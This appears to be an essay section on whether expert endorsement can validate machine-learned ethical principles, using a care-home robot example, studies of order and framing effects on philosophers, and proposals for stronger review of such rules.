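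Experts have reviewed rules more directly when the rules were not learned from cases. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that four experts read the ethical rules for an assistive care robot. They generally rated the rules as correct, but suggested clearer wording and pointed out missing or misused labels, and the researchers then made revisions. The experts' approval would be more convincing if they had also looked for situations in which the rules gave bad instructions.

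*PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks contracts against an organisation's policies, provides examples of more precise corrections to the coding, the rule and the verdict. In the coding example, a question about whether information had to be marked confidential included the words "at the time of disclosure", which could make the model overlook a valid requirement. In the rule example, the model had extracted the facts correctly, but the rule combined them in a way that raised a false warning, so reviewers removed some of its conditions. In the verdict example, they kept the rule and treated one contract as an exception. An exception is reasonable for a single odd contract, but if reviewers keep making similar exceptions, the rule probably needs another condition.

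*SAGE* (2026) shows how hard this is to do at scale. The system extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents of company guidelines. An automatic judge approved 71.4% of them and sent the rest to human reviewers. After the system removed duplicates, 2,698 rules had automatic approval and 1,081 still needed human review. To test the judge, experts labelled 300 rules without seeing its decisions, and the results suggested that it agreed with them. Such a test is essential because if 2% of the automatically approved rules were wrong, more than 50 faulty rules would pass without human review.

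## Whether expert endorsement shows that a principle is correct

A reviewer who checks rules extracted from a company's guidelines can compare them with the guidelines. No document settles whether an ethical principle is correct, so people who trust a learned principle often do so because experts approve of it. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Experts choose the same actions as the system in the cases they review.
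2. The principle therefore captures how experts judge dilemmas of this type.
3. The principle is therefore correct.

Anderson and Anderson reason roughly this way when they call GenEth's principles verified after a test comparing the system's choices with those of five ethicists. But each step can be true when the next is false. If an expert reads the principle itself and accepts it, that is more direct evidence for the second step, but the expert can still be wrong about the third.

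### Two rules that pass the same test

Suppose a robot in a care home hears a noise behind a resident's closed door and must decide whether to go in or wait outside. Its designers consider two duties, preventing harm and respecting privacy. Compared with waiting, going in is 0 to 4 points better at preventing harm and 0 to 4 points worse at respecting privacy. Five ethicists judge four cases and agree on all of them.

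Two simple rules fit the experts' verdicts. Under the "harm rule", the robot goes in if the duty differential on harm is at least 2. Under the "balance rule", it goes in if the gain on harm is greater than the loss on privacy.

| What the robot hears | Harm differential | Privacy differential | Ethicists | Harm rule | Balance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radio | 0 | −2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
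| A cough | +1 | −2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| A man calling out that he feels dizzy | +2 | −1 | Go in | Go in | Go in |
| A heavy fall, then silence | +4 | −2 | Go in | Go in | Go in |
| Next case: a woman slips in the bath and shouts at the robot to stay out | +2 | −3 | Not asked | Go in | Wait |

Both rules match all 20 of the ethicists' answers, so each would get a perfect score in a test on the first four cases. But the rules conflict in the bath case, where the robot walks in on the woman under the harm rule and stays out under the balance rule. The ethicists therefore cannot be judging by both rules, and they may not be judging by either.

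The rules give different answers for 7 of the 25 possible combinations of the two differentials. If the designers picked four combinations at random, they would miss all 7 about a quarter of the time. They would probably miss all 7 more often if they picked cases on which ethicists agree, because 6 of the 7 combine a harm differential of at least 2 with an equal or greater loss of privacy, and people are likely to disagree about such cases.

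Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that MedEthEx's clauses are only one of several ways to cover all the positive cases, and their two published versions of the system illustrate this. They propose checking a principle by looking for a case it gets wrong, but this works well only if someone searches among cases where rival rules give different answers. In the care home example, a hundred more cases about radios and coughs would not help, because the rival rules agree on them.

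Agreement on training cases is weaker evidence still, because it partly repeats the verdicts that the program learned from. The Andersons reasonably train on cases where ethicists agree, since a program needs some verdict to learn from, but easy cases are a poor test of a principle that will also apply to hard ones. Ethicists agree most easily on cases where their help matters least. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that most people would agree that stealing and lying are wrong, and that people may need moral expertise most in complex situations.

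The Andersons could reply that they want to keep machines out of contested cases anyway. That would limit the damage, but the machine would have to recognise which cases are contested. Neither care home rule lets it do this. The harm rule sends the robot into the bathroom just as it sends the robot to a man who has fallen.

### The case for moral expertise and the case against it

A principle that captured ethicists' judgement perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. The third step therefore depends on how well ethicists judge dilemmas.

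In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer opposed the view that moral philosophers have no special claim to know what people ought to do. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather facts and think, will probably reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

Later philosophers made a similar argument about judging hypothetical cases. Experiments had shown that irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, influence the judgements of people without philosophical training. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe the most popular response, which they call the expertise defence. Its supporters argue that findings about lay people do not necessarily apply to philosophers, who are experts in their field as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs.

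There is some evidence that philosophers reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, cite a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. In another study, philosophers did better than others on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers.

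The main argument against moral expertise is that nobody can check an ethicist's record. A moral dilemma has no result that shows who judged it correctly, unlike a chess game or a chemistry experiment. According to Schmittat and Burgmer, some scholars conclude that moral expertise cannot exist. This goes too far, because some people could judge better than others even if nobody could measure the difference. Still, the lack of a record means that we have to choose ethicists by their training and reputation rather than by how often they have been right.

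The evidence for expertise suggests that philosophers are good at evaluating arguments, which should help them read a rule, find its hidden commitments and invent cases in which it fails. The Andersons instead asked their ethicists to choose between two actions in a short scenario, and experiments give more reason to doubt philosophers' judgement on that kind of task.

### How order and wording sway philosophers

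Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, tested philosophers' judgement without needing to know the right answers, by checking whether the order in which philosophers read cases affected their verdicts. If it did, something other than the merits of the cases had influenced them.

In their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair came from the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, someone can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path.

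People tend to condemn Push whichever case they read first, but they tend to accept Switch if they read it first and condemn it if they read it after Push. The order influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced the other groups.

The order in which philosophers read the cases also influenced which principle they accepted. At the end of the study, they gave their views on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is a standard explanation of why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. The gap was much larger when the researchers also arranged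 a second pair of cases to shift opinion in the same direction.

The 2015 study tested whether greater expertise or more careful thought would remove these effects. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect on each case and imagine other versions of it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. A third trolley case, called Drop, replaced the push with a lever that opens a trapdoor under the victim.

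Participants also had to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die.

| Study and group | Judgement | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | Endorse double effect | Switch first: 62% | Push first: 46% |
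| 2012, philosophers, two pairs of cases | Endorse double effect | Order favouring the doctrine: 70% | Opposite order: 28% |
| 2012, PhDs working in ethics, two pairs of cases | Endorse double effect | Order favouring the doctrine: 62% | Opposite order: 29% |
| 2015, philosophers | Endorse double effect | Switch first: 59% | Push or Drop first: 62% |
| 2015, professors specialising in ethics | Rate both trolley cases the same | Switch first: 26% | Push or Drop first: 56% |
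| 2015, philosophers | Choose the risky programme | "Die": 79% | "Saved": 32% |
| 2015, other academics | Choose the risky programme | "Die": 83% | "Saved": 43% |

The last two rows combine the disease problem with a similar one about a nuclear accident, using whichever each person saw first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the effects did not shrink with reflection, self-reported expertise, familiarity with the problems or a stable opinion about them. The ethics specialists showed a larger order effect than other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

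The wording may have changed the question. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem, but answers to that problem moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording. Philosophers who knew about framing effects should also have recognised that the numbers were exact.

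The results for principles are mixed. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made no clear difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. But 32% of those who had read Drop, compared with 22% of those who had read Push, said that harming one person face to face to help others was better than doing so less personally. So an ethicist's endorsement of a learned principle could depend partly on which cases she has just considered.

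The order of the cases shifted some judgements more than others. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when people read it first to 4.2 when they read it second, while the rating of Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. These results therefore cast less doubt on verdicts that ethicists hold firmly, such as accepting the antibiotic patient's refusal, than on verdicts about dilemmas like the six that split GenEth's outside ethicists two to two.

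Horvath and Wiegmann later tested expert moral philosophers and lay people for five biases, after publicly registering their plan. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that will save five swimmers from a shark but divert the shark towards a fisherman. The question described the result either as saving the five or as killing the fisherman.

Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a strict criterion, the philosophers were biased only in a problem like the disease one, while lay people were also biased in the shark scenario. Wiegmann acknowledged in the online discussion that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects. Earlier researchers had found that philosophers judged their own actions differently from other people's,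 but neither group showed this bias. Philosophers may have an advantage on some kinds of question, but further experiments are needed to show which.

### Why agreement among five ethicists is weaker than it looks

Agreement is better evidence when people are unlikely to have made the same mistake separately, as when five strangers describe the same car leaving the scene of a crash. Five ethicists who learned from the same textbooks and read the same questionnaire are more likely to share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a principle is correct.

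Suppose each of five ethicists picks the right one of two actions 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all five agree, they are 1,024 times as likely to be right as wrong, since (0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁵ = 1,024. Now suppose their shared training leads all five to get one dilemma in ten wrong. If each ethicist is still right 80% of the time overall, she must be right about 89% of the time on the rest. The odds that a unanimous panel is right are then only about 5 to 1.

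Adding more ethicists with the same blind spot would not solve the problem. Under these assumptions, a unanimous panel of 20 would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Twenty people who judge independently will usually include a dissenter, so unanimity would often be a sign of the blind spot.

Ethicists who have never met can still make the same error because of how a question is worded. In a random panel of five philosophers from the 2015 study, a majority would favour the risky programme about 93% of the time with the "die" wording, but only about 19% of the time with the "saved" wording. The gap would be wider with a larger panel.

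Experts' judgements can also vary with their personality. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion was linked to judgements about free will even among people whose expertise had been confirmed by a test. A panel could therefore lean one way because its members have similar temperaments.

GenEth's outside ethicists disagreed on some dilemmas, which makes their agreement on the others somewhat more valuable. But no lay people answered the same questions, so the test cannot show how much of that agreement reflects ethical expertise. If lay people had agreed just as often, that would show the cases were easy.

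### Endorsement as evidence that people can revise

The strongest defence of expert review treats endorsement as evidence open to revision, as reflective equilibrium requires, and not as proof. According to *Moral judgments and intuitions* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conflict with clear intuitions, such as the judgement that slavery is immoral, counts against a theory "to at least some extent". An ethicist's endorsement of a principle gives others some reason to accept it until someone finds a better reason to reject it.

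Defenders can add that no standard free of human judgement is available. A critic who rejects the ethicists' verdicts has to rely on other moral judgements. Even in the experiments on bias, Schwitzgebel and Cushman count order as a bias because they assume that philosophers, on reflection, would not accept it as a legitimate influence. Order also affects what people see, but we don't conclude that we should stop trusting our eyes, because we can look again or ask someone standing elsewhere.

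This defence answers the demand for proof, but it requires someone to reconsider when ethicists dissent. It also requires outside criticism, because a group with a consistent prejudice can reach an equilibrium too. Doctors who all underestimate how well patients understand their illnesses could adjust their verdicts and principles until they fitted together perfectly, and the result would still be unfair to patients.

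Anderson and colleagues argue that MedEthEx's result supports reflective equilibrium because the method produced a plausible principle. This is weak evidence, since the principle is bound to seem plausible to people who already accepted the verdicts it was learned from.

The experiments also suggest that the verdicts themselves may be unstable. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, a reader suggested that philosophers who choose a principle to fit their verdicts may be doing ethics properly. Schwitzgebel replied that his concern was with verdicts that depend on influences the philosophers would not endorse. If a verdict depended on which case the philosopher happened to read first, a program that learned from it would turn that order effect into a permanent rule. Asking the same ethicist about the same case a month later, in different words, would help to identify these unstable verdicts.

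### What "correct" could mean

How much expert endorsement establishes also depends on what makes a principle correct. For a relativist, a principle is correct only relative to the standards of a particular society or person. If so, approval by five ethicists is good evidence of the standards those five accept, but little evidence of what is correct in a care home whose residents have different standards. Finding out the residents' standards would require asking them.

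Even on this view, a single questionnaire may mislead, because people can be wrong about their own moral commitments, as Horvath points out in the discussion of his and Wiegmann's study. If a change of wording can reverse an ethicist's answer, one answer may not show what she is committed to.

Moral realists hold that some principles are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, ethicists' endorsement of a principle is evidence that it is correct only to the extent that their judgments are reliable. Some realists are intuitionists, who hold, as Dabbagh explains, that some moral propositions are self-evident, so intuition can justify believing them without further argument. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objects that framing effects undermine this kind of justification.

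Even Ross's intuitionism gives limited support to a learned principle. He thought that the prima facie duties were self-evident, but that people could have only a fallible opinion about what to do when those duties conflict. A learned principle applies to those conflicts. An ethicist who accepts Ross's theory could be certain that harming a patient counts against an action and still be unsure whether MedEthEx ranks harm correctly.

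The Andersons reject relativism, partly because relativists cannot criticise a society that approves of slavery. By the same argument, ethicists cannot make a principle correct by agreeing on it, any more than a society can make slavery right by approving of it. Aristotle defended slavery, although he thought about ethics as carefully as anyone in his time.

### Who has a right to be asked

A care home could wrong its residents by adopting a principle without consulting them, even if what the principle requires is correct. Misselhorn argues that moral decisions must be justified to the people they affect. This argument is partly about legitimacy, meaning who may decide which principles other people will live under, so it does not depend on showing that ethicists make mistakes.

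The Andersons' own work suggests why expertise does not settle whether a principle is correct. The doctor knows far more about infections than the patient who refuses antibiotics, yet MedEthEx advises her to accept his refusal because the decision concerns his body. Similarly, ethicists may know more about ethics than the residents of a care home, but a robot will watch, remind and report the residents.

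Perhaps a correct principle would already take residents' wishes into account. It would then probably require someone to ask the residents what they want, and a team that didn't ask would be violating its own principle.

Consulting the people affected has limits too. A majority of residents might approve a rule that lets a robot ignore the protests of a neighbour with dementia, but their approval would not make the rule fair to her. Some people are also hard to consult in advance. A car company cannot ask every pedestrian its cars might pass, although an elected government can set rules on their behalf.

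The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the ethicists are wrong about medication reports, the team should change the rule. If they are right but nobody asked the residents, the home should ask them, and it may have to respect a refusal. The home could stop the robot from reporting one resident's missed pills without affecting anyone else, but it would need a fair way for residents to decide together on shared matters such as the television remote.

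### What would make a review more convincing

Before they ran their test, the Andersons wrote that researchers should reveal and compare the principles behind both the machine's decisions and the ethicist's, but their questionnaire compared only the choices. A stronger review would compare both choices and principles, and it would start with reviewers from outside the team. These reviewers should come from different countries and ethical traditions, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Nurses and patients could serve as a comparison group by answering the same questions. The project ethicist could also take part, but the team should report her answers separately.

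At least two other people should then score each case description without knowing the verdict or seeing each other's scores, and the team should publish how often they agreed. If one scores the loss of privacy in the bath case as 1 point and the other as 3, the team has found a problem before anyone judges the rule.

The test cases should be held out from training, and some should be adversarial, or designed to make the principle fail. A program could list the combinations of scores on which rival rules disagree even though they fit the same training verdicts. In the care home example, it would find the 7 combinations that the original test missed, and the ethicists' verdict on the bath case alone would rule out at least one of the two rules. Reviewers should read the cases in different orders, and some should see each result described as lives saved while others see it described as deaths.

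After judging the cases, the reviewers should read both the formal rule and its English version, so that they have a chance to notice faults like the conflicting answers GenEth's driving rule gives. Reading the rule would also make better use of their training, because they would be evaluating an argument and looking for counterexamples. A reward for the first person to find a serious counterexample would encourage them to search.

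Finally, the team should decide in advance what result would count as failure, then publish the votes on every case, the reviewers' reasons, and what it changed in response. A single agreement rate is of little use to a care home deciding whether to let a robot act on the rule. If the manager could see that half of the outside ethicists rejected one of the rule's answers, she could have the robot call a nurse in that situation.
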